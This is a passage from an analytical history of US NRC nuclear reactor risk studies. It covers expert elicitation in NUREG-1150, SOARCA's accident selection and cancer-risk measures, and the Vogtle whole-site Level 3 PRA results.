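The NRC weighted the experts equally because many studies had found that this simple rule performed best. The rule gives a lot of influence to whoever states the highest probability. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which the Reactor Safety Study had used for common-cause failures, would be 1 in 10,000. A reader who saw only the average would not know that one expert considered the event almost impossible.

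Expert judgement was useful even where experiments existed. In 1987 Sandia pressurised a scale model of a concrete containment until it failed. Organisations from several countries had predicted where and at what pressure it would fail, but only one prediction was close. The panels therefore had to consider both the test result and why most of the calculations were wrong.

### The Peach Bottom liner

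Averaging the experts' judgements caused the most trouble over the steel shell, or liner, of Peach Bottom's containment, which closely surrounds the reactor vessel. If molten fuel broke through the bottom of the vessel, it might spread across the concrete floor and melt a hole in the shell. Radioactive material would then escape into the surrounding building without first passing through the pool of water meant to trap it. Whether the shell melted would depend on how much material came out, how hot and runny it was, and whether water covered the floor.

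The experts split into two camps. One thought the melt would almost certainly breach the steel, and the other thought it almost certainly would not. Suppose that three of six experts put the chance at 0.95 and the other three at 0.05. The average is 0.5, which none of them believes. If one expert from the second camp had been unavailable and someone from the first had served instead, the average would have been 0.65. The reverse change would have given 0.35.

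An average of 0.5 is a reasonable summary for someone who must bet once and has no reason to prefer either camp. It does not mean that the steel would fail in half of all such accidents, because both camps thought the physics would lead to nearly the same outcome every time. They disagreed about which outcome. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, each camp was making a claim about a frequency, and the 0.5 describes the state of knowledge about that frequency.

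The sampling preserved some of this disagreement because the analysts averaged whole distributions, not just single numbers. With the invented figures, about half the runs would use a value near 0.95 and half a value near 0.05, so the final range would include both views. The mean risk would still lie between them and depend on who sat on the panel.

*Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3* (Taylor, 1991) gave the commissioners a summary of the outside reviews, in which one committee wrote that the result for the shell "depends critically on the composition of the expert panel". The committee wanted the question better resolved because the offsite consequences were severe and the uncertainty very large. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards observed that the two drafts had treated the question quite differently, although the evidence had not changed much. The NRC agreed that it needed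 more research on the shell and had some under way.

### Results for Surry and Peach Bottom

For accidents that start inside the plant, NUREG-1150 gives Surry a mean core damage frequency of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 25,000. The 5th percentile is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ (one in 147,000) and the 95th is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ (one in 7,700). Station blackouts contribute the most to the mean.

The mean is close to the Reactor Safety Study's overall estimate of one in 20,000, and the two ranges are similarly wide. The 95th percentile is 19 times the 5th, while the earlier study's factor of five either way makes the top of its range 25 times the bottom. This similarity does not show that the old error bounds were right, because the new range covers only accidents that start inside the plant, and the old one was supposed to cover all accidents.

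The external events changed the picture much more:

| Cause of core damage at Surry | Mean frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Failures inside the plant | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fire | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Earthquakes, using Livermore's hazard estimates | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Earthquakes, using the utilities' hazard estimates | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Fire added more than a quarter to the core damage frequency from internal failures, and earthquakes added about 60 to 290 percent, though the Reactor Safety Study had judged both unimportant.

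The two earthquake figures also provide a rare test of expert elicitation. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and EPRI, the utilities' research institute, had each asked panels of experts how often earthquakes of different strengths would strike sites in the eastern United States. Both used formal methods, and the NRC considered both fundamentally sound. Yet the estimate of Surry's earthquake risk changes by a factor of nearly five depending on which result is used. Part of the gap came from differences in method, but someone using only one result could not have known that an equally respectable study would give such a different answer.

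The estimate for Peach Bottom fell further than Surry's. The Reactor Safety Study's release categories for the boiling water plant add up to about one core melt in 34,000 reactor-years. The new estimate for internal failures at Peach Bottom was below one in 100,000, and so was Grand Gulf's. The NRC warned that, with figures that low, events the analysts had not considered might matter more than the ones they had.

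### The health objectives and the missing earthquakes

The NRC compared the plants with its two health objectives by calculating the average risk of early death for a person within a mile of the site boundary and the average risk of fatal cancer for a person within ten miles. The American Nuclear Society's reviewers concluded that all five plants met the objectives.

That conclusion leaves out earthquakes, which may cause most of the core damage at Surry. The analysts had estimated deaths from reactor accidents caused by earthquakes, but the NRC did not report the results in its summary. It argued that an earthquake strong enough to melt a core would also wreck older houses and perhaps dams, so the radiation deaths would need to be compared with deaths from the earthquake itself, which nobody had an agreed method for estimating. One earlier study had suggested that the reactor's share of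 the deaths would be very small, but it had not looked at Surry or Peach Bottom.

The Nuclear Society's reviewers supported the omission, while the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the results might have revealed weaknesses in the containments. The NRC's argument is a reason to print deaths caused by the reactor alongside deaths the earthquake causes in other ways, with a warning about the latter, but it is a weak reason to leave out the reactor deaths. The objectives limit the risk from the reactor, and that risk is no lower because the earthquake also kills people in other ways.

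### Zion

Zion had the highest core damage frequency of the five plants, for a reason Sandia had already found when it reviewed the owner's study. A loss of the component cooling water system could make the seals on the main coolant pumps leak and also disable the pumps that should replace the lost water.

One expert panel estimated how often a pipe in this cooling system would break. Another considered how badly the seals would leak, and its answers also fell into two clusters. The reviewers pointed out that an experiment could settle the seal question, which is a good reason to run one instead of polling more experts.

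The NRC finished its review of the owner's study in 1985, but the plant that the analysts described in 1988 still had the weakness. Commonwealth Edison then committed to changes, including a backup supply of cooling water for the pumps that cool the seals. In 1990 the NRC staff proposed to account for these changes in the final report. They recalculated Zion's mean frequency and plotted the new value, which was lower and much closer to those of Surry and Sequoyah, beside the original. Compared with the dispute over the liner, this was a simple success for risk assessment, because the analysts could trace a high number to a particular fault that the owner could fix.

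### Reviews of the 1989 draft

Two committees reviewed the second draft in detail. The NRC set up one, led by Herbert Kouts, a former member of the Lewis group. It published its findings as NUREG-1420 in August 1990. The American Nuclear Society's committee, led by Leo LeSage of Argonne National Laboratory, had reported in June. The Kouts committee called NUREG-1150 "a good report" and in most respects the state of the art. LeSage's committee called it "a major achievement" that should replace the Reactor Safety Study. Both thought the use of experts had greatly improved and urged the NRC to publish without further analysis.

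The two verdicts are not fully independent, because LeSage also sat on the Kouts committee. So did Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study. The committees also had a long list of complaints, many of which the NRC accepted. The analysts had left out sabotage, the effect of management quality, and operator actions that make an accident worse. The Kouts committee advised caution about any core damage frequency much below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and about comparing plants with each other or with the health objectives.

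The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was disappointed that the staff drew almost no general conclusions from NUREG-1150, which had taken nearly five years and cost $17 million. It also wanted only people who thoroughly understood the report's limitations to use the results.

### Remaining objections to expert judgement

The Advisory Committee's sharpest comment, about the behaviour of a melting core and the containment, was that "with insufficient information there can be no experts". It thought that the level of detail in these parts of the analysis gave the impression that the analysts knew more than they did, and that both the means and the uncertainty ranges were doubtful. The staff replied that they had used wide distributions where knowledge was poor. Wide distributions help only if the experts can tell how little they know. The training on overconfidence could not establish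 whether they could, because it used almanac questions with known answers, and most questions about severe accidents could not yet be answered.

Reviewers also objected to the choice of experts. The Kouts committee thought that the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. According to Taylor, the study paid about 30 percent of the experts, other NRC projects supported 45 percent, and the nuclear industry supported 25 percent. That leaves few experts without a stake in either the regulator or the industry, though it doesn't show that any of them slanted their answers. The staff had tried to recruit two specialists from outside reactor safety. One withdrew because he felt uncomfortable applying his knowledge to reactor accidents, and the other taught himself enough about reactor risk to contribute.

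In some cases the analysts relied on opinion where they could have calculated. After a containment failure, hot steam might disable the pumps that keep the core cool. The experts estimated that equipment would fail 70 to 80 percent of the time once the temperature exceeded its qualified limit. The Kouts committee complained that nobody had calculated how hot the equipment would get. The staff answered that the experts had received data on equipment tolerances and on the temperatures at which lubricants break down, but these data were not the calculation the committee had asked for.

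Some answers were also hard to combine. Three experts considered whether a hot pipe would burst before the reactor vessel failed. According to the committee, only one supplied a distribution, while the other two said roughly that the pipe would always fail if it got hot enough for long enough. The committee could not see how the analysts had combined these answers into a probability. The staff disagreed, saying that two of the experts had supplied continuous distributions and the third a single value. The main advantage of formal elicitation is that it leaves a record others can check, so readers should be able to tell which account is right.

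The Kouts committee nevertheless preferred formal elicitation to the usual alternative, in which analysts make the same judgements informally and do not always write them down. This comparison is the best argument for what the NRC did, because no risk study can avoid judgement. Someone has to decide which computer code to trust and whether an experiment applies to a real plant. Formal elicitation makes those decisions visible, though it cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack.

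Both the committee and the staff expected the full procedure to be too slow and expensive to repeat often. The NRC was slow to standardise a replacement. The NRC's *Discussion and Detailed Descriptions for Options 1 and 2* records that in March 2011 the commissioners asked for guidance to make the agency's use of expert judgement consistent. The staff published it in November 2024 as *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024).

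## SOARCA and the dispute over its assumptions

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC re-examined how a severe accident would unfold if attackers caused it. Its analysts used newer codes and more detailed plant data than earlier studies had, and concluded that some of those studies had exaggerated the harm too much to be useful for describing a likely accident. The staff proposed a new public study in December 2005, and the commissioners approved the plan the following April. Work on the study, called State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), began in 2007.

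The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, published in November 2012, says the project aimed to find the realistic outcomes of severe accidents, test the value of safety equipment added since 2001, and update the 1982 siting study. The NRC also wanted better figures to give the public. In *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses*, a paper written for the commissioners when he was the agency's senior staff official, Reyes (2008) complained that advocacy groups rarely mentioned the 1982 study's moderate results and often quoted its worst.

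### A cut-off instead of a full PRA

The SOARCA team used core damage frequency as a stand-in for risk because neither plant in the study, Peach Bottom or Surry, had a current Level 3 PRA that covered both internal failures and external events. Such a PRA would have followed every important accident through to its effects on health. The team took accident sequences from existing Level 1 studies, grouped those with similar timing and safety-system failures, and added up the frequencies in each group. It then analysed groups with a frequency of at least one in a million per reactor-year, or one in 10 million for accidents in which the containment fails early or the radioactivity bypasses it.

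The team left out several kinds of accident altogether:

- accidents at more than one reactor on a site, because the NRC applies its safety goals to each reactor separately
- accidents during shutdown or at low power
- earthquakes strong enough to break the containment and damage the core together, because estimates of the size of the hole were too uncertain
- accidents in spent fuel pools, because the NRC had concluded from recent research that the risk was low
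- attacks, because the details might help an attacker

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected to the cut-off in February 2008. Nourbakhsh sent the committee's reasoning to the NRC's research office in *ACRS Recommendations on SOARCA* (2008). In modern full-scope PRAs, the accidents that matter most to the public do not always contribute much to core damage frequency or begin with a containment bypass. Lowering the cut-off can greatly increase both the number of such accidents and their share of the risk. The committee wanted Level 3 PRAs for both plants before the NRC extended the study to other plants.

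The staff replied that the extra accidents would not be the main contributors to the risk. The NRC added, in a letter that Pelton forwarded to one of the commissioners, that SOARCA "was not meant to be a risk study" (*Office of Research Response to ACRS Regarding SOARCA Level-3 PRA*, 2008). Nourbakhsh told the committee's chairman that the approach relied "solely on beliefs" about which accidents could safely be left out (*Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Report on State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses*, 2008).

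NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2008) shows that the commissioners were divided. Gregory Jaczko sided with the committee and wanted no cut-off, but the cut-off stayed. Dale Klein, the chairman, opposed Level 3 PRAs for the two plants at that stage. Peter Lyons suggested a separate Level 3 study of one plant, to be done later so that it would not delay SOARCA.

### The accidents and their results

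Station blackouts dominated the list. In the long-term version, an earthquake cuts off all alternating current, but batteries still power the controls for steam-driven cooling pumps. The core starts to melt after 9 to 16 hours. In the short-term version, the plant also loses its batteries or the tank that supplies water to the pumps, and melting can begin within one to three hours.

At Surry, the team also studied two ways for radioactivity to bypass the containment. In one, hot gas from the melting core bursts a steam generator tube during a short-term blackout. The other is an interfacing-systems loss-of-coolant accident, in which low-pressure piping breaks outside the containment. Its frequency was below the cut-off, but the team included it because NUREG-1150 had found it important.

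The team worked out what operators would do by talking through each accident with plant staff. It then used MELCOR to calculate the release and MACCS2 to calculate the doses. In the consequence model, the team divided the population into six groups that responded differently to the emergency, and assumed that the earthquake had destroyed long bridges and some roads.

The team ran most accidents twice. In the mitigated run, operators successfully used the emergency equipment added after 2001. In the unmitigated run, they did not. The NRC's results for an average person within ten miles, using the linear no-threshold model, were:

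| Accident | Frequency per reactor-year | Hours until release, unmitigated | Chance of fatal cancer if it happens, unmitigated | Annual risk, unmitigated | Mitigated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, long-term blackout | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No core damage |
| Peach Bottom, short-term blackout, cooling pump started by hand | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | No core damage |
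| Peach Bottom, short-term blackout, pump not started | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | Not analysed |
| Surry, long-term blackout | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 45 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No core damage |
| Surry, short-term blackout | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Core melts, containment lasts about 66 hours |
| Surry, short-term blackout with burst tube | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Cancer risk almost unchanged |
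| Surry, interfacing-systems accident | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 13 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹² | No core damage |

The interfacing-systems accident released 16 percent of the core's iodine. In the other unmitigated runs, iodine and caesium releases were generally between 0.5 and 2 percent.

The most surprising result came from the burst steam generator tube, which analysts had long expected to cause a large, early release. In the MELCOR calculation, a pipe inside the containment failed soon after the tube, so most of the radioactivity flowed into the containment instead of out through the steam generator. The NRC cautioned that this might not happen at every pressurised water reactor.

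For Surry, the unmitigated annual risks add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 2,000 times below the NRC's cancer objective of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The sum is incomplete because the objective covers all accidents and SOARCA covered only a few. If the team missed an accident that happens once in 10 million reactor-years and gives people nearby a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal cancer, that accident alone would add 10⁻⁹ and more than double Surry's total. But for the risk to reach the objective, that accident would have to happen once in 5,000 reactor-years, far more often than any accident in the table. SOARCA is therefore decent evidence that Surry meets the cancer objective, but poor evidence of how far below it the plant's risk is. The NRC advised caution about any estimated risk below 10⁻⁷ a year, which includes every annual risk in the table.

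### Early deaths and the 1982 release

The NRC compared SOARCA with SST1, the worst of the five releases in the siting study. SST1 begins 1.5 hours into the accident and releases 45 percent of the iodine and 67 percent of the caesium, compared with 70 and 50 percent in the corresponding category of the Reactor Safety Study. The siting study estimated that SST1 would cause an average of 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry. SOARCA estimated no early deaths for any accident except the interfacing-systems one, for which it put the risk of early death to a person within a mile of the site boundary at about 10⁻¹⁴. SOARCA's releases were smaller and later than SST1, and most people near the plant had left before the plume arrived or soon afterwards.

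In 1982 the NRC staff specified the release, and Sandia calculated how many people it would kill. The SOARCA team instead chose accidents mainly by frequency and calculated what each would release. It also excluded earthquakes that both damage the core and break the containment, which are probably the closest modern equivalent of SST1. Its finding of zero early deaths in the chosen accidents therefore does not mean that an SST1-sized release would now kill nobody.

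In *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Project*, a 2012 letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called SOARCA "a major step forward" in the analysis of selected accidents but warned against comparing it with the siting study without stating the differences. Neither plant had a modern seismic PRA, so the SOARCA team had estimated the frequencies of its earthquake scenarios partly by judgement. The committee could not tell what fraction of the risk SOARCA had captured.

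In its *Staff Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the NRC staff conceded that SOARCA might not have captured the total risk but believed that it covered most of that risk. They had added text to the report on the limits of the comparison with the 1982 study. To compare cancer risks more fairly, they had also run that study's SST1 release through SOARCA's own consequence model. The 1982 release still gave higher cancer risks, though the gap narrowed when they averaged over everyone within 50 miles.

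There was also good evidence that some routes to a release like SST1 had become less plausible. The committee listed three kinds of early containment failure that the team had ruled out after 25 years of research: a steam explosion that breaks both the reactor vessel and the containment, a pressure surge from molten fuel sprayed into a pressurised water reactor's containment, and the melting of Peach Bottom's steel liner. The experts for NUREG-1150 had disagreed about the liner, and the team ruled out its melting only where water covers the floor.

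The committee objected to a sentence in the NRC's public brochure, which said that SOARCA did not examine every accident in a typical PRA "even though it includes the important scenarios". The committee wrote in May that this overstated how complete the study was. The same claim appears in the executive summary of the final report, six months later.

### Credit for portable equipment and operators

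After 2001 the NRC required plants to prepare for fires and explosions that destroy large areas of a site. Owners bought portable diesel pumps and power supplies, and wrote procedures for running steam-driven pumps by hand. In SOARCA's mitigated runs this equipment prevented core damage in most of the blackouts. The NRC's public summary, *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)*, lists first the finding that existing resources and procedures can stop an accident, slow it down or reduce its impact.

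The Advisory Committee pointed out that the mitigated runs gave these measures full credit and the unmitigated runs gave them none. A PRA would normally include a human reliability analysis, which estimates how often operators fail at each task. The team did not do this analysis, so nobody could say how likely either outcome was.

The NRC answered that the team had checked the actions in other ways. The team visited the plants in 2007, 2010 and 2011, walked through the steps with plant staff, and estimated how long it would take to gather people and tools and connect the equipment, allowing extra time after an earthquake. For the interfacing-systems accident, operators also went through their procedures in a simulator. These checks show that a prepared crew could do the work in time, but not how often a crew would succeed at night after a major earthquake, with some members injured or unable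 to reach the plant.

The missing probability is easy to place in the calculation. If *f* is the frequency of the accident, *m* the chance that mitigation prevents core damage and *c* the conditional cancer risk without it, then:

annual risk = f × (1 − m) × c

For the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom:

- If mitigation never works (m = 0), the risk is 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 9 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- If it works nine times in ten (m = 0.9), the risk is 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹.
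- If it always works (m = 1), the risk is zero.

The NRC's table gives the first figure, so the low cancer risks in the table do not depend on the portable equipment. The lack of a human reliability analysis mainly weakens the claim that operators can stop these accidents.

The team did, however, credit operators with some actions in the unmitigated runs. In one Peach Bottom run, it assumed that operators would start a steam-driven cooling pump without electricity, and it counted this as unmitigated because the action was already in the plant's procedures. If operators do not start the pump, the release begins nine hours earlier and the conditional cancer risk roughly triples. The committee thought a short-term blackout would progress too quickly for portable equipment to help. In the mitigated run that avoided core damage, operators also started the pump by hand, and the team did not test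 what the portable equipment could do if they failed.

Another weakness was that owners had bought the equipment for each site, not for each reactor, though some planned to buy more. Peach Bottom and Surry each have two reactors, and an earthquake that blacks out one could easily black out both. By excluding accidents involving more than one reactor at a site, the team avoided the question of which reactor would get the pump. The NRC thought that including such accidents would not greatly change its findings about individual risk, but acknowledged that it would need an explicit analysis to confirm this.

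In the accident with a burst steam-generator tube, even successful mitigation reduced the conditional cancer risk only from 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, although it delayed the containment's failure by about 46 hours. In the mitigated short-term blackout at Surry, the containment would fail at about 66 hours. The team did not calculate the resulting doses, because it judged that workers could bring in more equipment from outside and have it running within 48 hours.

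### Outside reviewers and public comments

Klein had wanted outside reviewers to judge whether these assumptions were credible and whether the NRC needed Level 3 PRAs to support them. The NRC appointed 11 reviewers, who met its staff five times between July 2009 and December 2011. They included people from the Electric Power Research Institute, the French nuclear safety institute, several engineering consultancies and two universities. None came from an organisation critical of nuclear power. Each reviewer wrote a separate letter so that the NRC would get individual views instead of a compromise.

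The reviewers prompted several extra calculations and questioned how the study modeled the failure of the bottom of the reactor vessel. In MELCOR, the hot steel slowly stretches until it tears. But a boiling water reactor has a drain pipe at the bottom of the vessel, and other analyses suggested that in some accidents this pipe would fail first. The staff replied that experiments on one-fifth-scale models supported failure by tearing and that the difference in timing did not matter much. They admitted that their model of such pipes was too simple to calculate how molten fuel would flow through the drain. The Advisory Committee thought the staff might not have explored the question enough.

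The public could comment on the draft from 31 January to 29 February 2012, and the NRC held meetings with residents near both plants. The comments covered the scope of the study, the choice of accidents, the accident and consequence models, and the emergency response. The NRC published a summary of the comments with its replies.

### Individual risk or total deaths

SOARCA gives the average person's risk of a fatal cancer within set distances of the plant, but not the total number of cancer deaths. This was a deliberate change from earlier consequence studies. The plan that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved in 2006 called for staff to report cancer deaths under a range of dose thresholds, but according to a later draft staff paper, some staff worried about explaining such results to the public.

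Reyes presented six options in March 2008 and recommended individual risk. He cited the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which had advised against predicting cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses to large populations. Individual risk could also be compared directly with the NRC's safety goals and with people's ordinary risk of cancer. The commissioners all voted for his recommendation.

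Jaczko explained the objection to totals with an example that compares two cases. In one, 100,000 people each receive a dose of 10 millisieverts (a millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert). In the other, 10 million people each receive 0.1 millisieverts. The collective dose in both cases is 1,000 person-sieverts, so at a risk of 0.05 fatal cancers per sievert, the linear model predicts 50 deaths in each. The total doesn't show that each person in the smaller group runs 100 times the risk.

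An individual risk hides the size of the population, as a calculation with SOARCA's own figures shows. In the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom, an average person within ten miles has a 9 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a fatal cancer, or about 1 in 11,000. Suppose that 50,000 people live in that area:

50,000 × 9 × 10⁻⁵ = 4.5 deaths

Now suppose that 5 million people live within 50 miles and that their average risk is a fifth as large:

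5,000,000 × 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ = 90 deaths

The populations and the lower risk are invented, but they show how the average can fall while the total rises. Multiplying those 90 deaths by the accident's frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶ gives 0.00027 expected deaths per reactor-year.

In *Estimating Latent Cancer Risk in SOARCA*, Cochran and McKinzie (2008) wrote to the commissioners on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They accepted that individual risk helps individuals make decisions, but argued that society needs the collective dose to decide which safety measures are worth buying. They also objected to the use of averages, because someone who lives downwind may run a much higher risk than the average for the whole circle, and because radioactive iodine is more dangerous to children than to adults. They proposed a graph showing how many people would exceed each level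 of risk, so that readers who believed in a threshold could choose their own.

Jaczko also wanted separate figures for groups with different risks. Lyons thought several figures would confuse people. He quoted a former ICRP chairman, who said that if the risk to the most exposed person is trivial, "the total risk is trivial" however many people are exposed. But a one in a million risk, which most people would ignore, means 300 deaths in a population of 300 million. A government deciding whether to spend money on preventing an accident has reason to care about those deaths.

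The graph that Cochran and McKinzie proposed would have met most of the objections on both sides. It would have shown Jaczko's two populations as different while letting readers work out a total.

The measure also left out the harm to people who had to move. In September 2008 the commissioners' secretary told the staff not to delay SOARCA to add economic consequences, although Jaczko and Lyons wanted the NRC to develop a way to estimate them. SOARCA therefore reported the lower cancer risk from keeping people off contaminated land, but not the cost of doing so.

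### Thresholds beside the linear model

Reyes conceded that no specific scientific evidence supported either the linear no-threshold model or any particular cut-off for low doses. He recommended showing results for the linear model alongside results that ignored doses below 0.1 millisieverts a year. Lyons reluctantly supported the linear model, while Jaczko wanted it as the main model because the NRC based its rules on it.

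The final report used higher thresholds. One excluded annual doses below about 6.2 millisieverts, the average American's dose from natural and medical sources. Another followed the Health Physics Society, a professional body, which advises against estimating health effects from doses below 50 millisieverts in a year or 100 in a lifetime.

The background threshold cut the estimated cancer risk by a factor of about 100 for the smaller releases and about three for the larger ones. The difference comes from the rules for returning home. Most of SOARCA's cancer risk falls on people who move back once the dose has dropped to about 5 millisieverts a year, just below the threshold, so the model treats many years of exposure as harmless. In the invented example above, a hundredfold cut would reduce the 90 deaths to about one.

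Cochran and McKinzie had already identified the problem with this approach when they criticised the 0.1 millisievert version. An accident adds to the background dose people already receive, so any threshold for cancer should apply to the total. Someone who receives 6.2 millisieverts a year from background and another 5 from the accident has a total of 11.2, so counting the accident's share as harmless requires a threshold of at least 11.2, not 6.2. Their objection means the NRC's background threshold had little logic behind it, though it does not prove the linear model right.

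The staff included the linear results partly because they expected somebody else to calculate them if they did not. This was sensible, because readers can see that even the highest of the published cancer risks is small. The wider argument over the linear model has continued. In *UCS Perspectives on the Regulatory Application of LNT and ALARA*, a presentation to the NRC, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said there was no technical or practical basis for dropping the model from the radiation rules (Lyman, 2025). He noted that in 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to drop it.

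### The uncertainty analyses

The SOARCA team called its results "best estimates" without defining the term. After talking to the staff, the Advisory Committee concluded that it meant the most likely outcome, which can be far below the average when the uncertainty is large. For a lognormal distribution with 90 percent of its values within a factor of ten of the median, the average is about 19 times the most likely value. If SOARCA's figures for Surry were too low by that factor, the total cancer risk would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ a year, still less than one-hundredth of the NRC's objective.

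The first uncertainty analysis covered the unmitigated long-term blackout at Peach Bottom. The analysts sampled uncertain inputs to both MELCOR and MACCS2 and planned to compare the average result with the original estimate. The committee found that their draft gave conflicting accounts of how they had chosen the inputs, describing a formal ranking process in one place and an informal survey of specialists in another. It also thought some of the continuing work could change the published estimates, and it wanted future teams to do both kinds of analysis together.

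The staff agreed in principle, but said that both needed the same specialists and that the main results should be published first because of public interest. By then, the preliminary uncertainty results showed timing similar to that in the original calculation. This supported the finding that the release would take many hours to begin, but could not confirm its size or the cancer risk.

The committee's highest priority for further work was an uncertainty analysis for Surry, which had the higher estimated accident frequencies. The staff recommended one for a station blackout there, along with a study of a plant with an ice-lined containment. That study examined Sequoyah, and the analysts combined the main calculation and the uncertainty analysis in one project, as the committee had advised. NRC's *ACRS 2017 Letter Reports* lists the committee's review of the Sequoyah work in November 2017,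 and *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (Ghosh, Osborn and colleagues, 2018) presents its methods and insights.

The Sequoyah results could extend SOARCA to another type of containment but could not confirm the estimates for the first two plants. The Peach Bottom analysis tested those estimates more directly, but it took the accident's frequency as given and covered only one of the accidents on the list. It could not answer the committee's original question of how much risk came from the accidents the team had left out.

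## The whole-site study of the Vogtle plant

In September 2011, while work on SOARCA continued, the commissioners told the NRC staff to carry out a Level 3 PRA of an entire nuclear site. The NRC had not sponsored a Level 3 study since NUREG-1150, which covered only accidents that start in a single reactor at full power. The new study was to cover two reactors, the pools and dry casks that hold their used fuel, all internal and external hazards, and periods when a reactor is shut down. This scope included nearly everything SOARCA had left out, except deliberate attacks.

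### The plant and its data

The published volumes refer only to a "reference plant". A short project summary, NRC's *Full-Scope Site Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (2013), identifies it as Units 1 and 2 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, two nearly identical pressurised water reactors run by Southern Nuclear. The NRC had asked the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, to help it find a volunteer plant. The study excluded Vogtle's two newer reactors, Units 3 and 4, which have since started up, so it covers only half of the reactors now on the site.

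Southern Nuclear provided its information voluntarily, and the NRC staff modelled the plant as it stood in 2012. They changed some of the information to match the assumptions and methods the NRC uses in its own plant models. The NRC says in the volumes that it will not base any decision about the plant on these reports alone. That promise probably made it easier to find a volunteer, but it means nobody has to act on the results.

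The work took almost 15 years. The NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)* dates the first drafts to April 2022, more than a decade after the order. Drafts on fires, earthquakes and high winds followed in 2023, and drafts on shutdown, the fuel pools and the combined site in 2025. In its *Interim Letter on Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2023), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that the Fukushima accident had diverted staff from the project and that some planned analyses would never be done. The committee still expected the study to be the most comprehensive PRA the NRC had performed.

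### Results for one reactor

By the time the drafts appeared, the plant had changed since 2012. After Fukushima's three meltdowns, the NRC had ordered owners to prepare for a long loss of power, and the industry had responded with FLEX, a programme that combines installed equipment that can survive natural hazards with portable equipment kept on the site and, if necessary, more from elsewhere. The staff therefore calculated most results twice, once for the plant as it was in 2012 and once with FLEX and a few other improvements.

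*U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues, 2023) covers one reactor at power. Another volume in the series (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025) covers the same reactor during shutdown. The figures for the fuel pools come from *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper by NRC staff and former staff.

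| Source of the accident | Core damage, 2012 plant | Core damage, with FLEX | Cancer risk, 2012 plant | Cancer risk, with FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and floods inside the plant | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Fires inside the plant | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Earthquakes | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| High winds | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
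| **Total at power** | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shutdown, internal failures only | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Spent fuel pools, all hazards | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ (releases) | – | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | – |

The cancer columns give the yearly risk of fatal cancer for an average person within ten miles, using the linear no-threshold model. The at-power figures are per year of running time, and the others are per calendar year. The difference is small because the reactor runs about 93 percent of the time.

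For the 2012 plant at power, the cancer risk is about 30 times below the NRC's health objective. With FLEX, it is 50 times below. The risk of early death is less than one in a trillion a year, hundreds of thousands of times below its objective. The 2012 plant's core damage frequency exceeds the NRC's subsidiary benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year by half, while with FLEX it is just under the benchmark. Sancaktar and colleagues describe the margins for core damage and large early releases as "noticeably less" than those for the health objectives, which understates the problem for the 2012 plant because it has no margin for core damage.

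The cancer risk for the 2012 plant is also about 70 times the total for SOARCA's unmitigated accidents at Surry. This is because Vogtle's core damage frequency is about seven times the sum for the Surry accidents, and the average core melt in the Vogtle study is about ten times as dangerous to a person nearby. The two plants and their surroundings differ, so this is not a clean test of SOARCA. But one would expect such a gap if the Advisory Committee was right that a few selected accidents could miss much of the risk.

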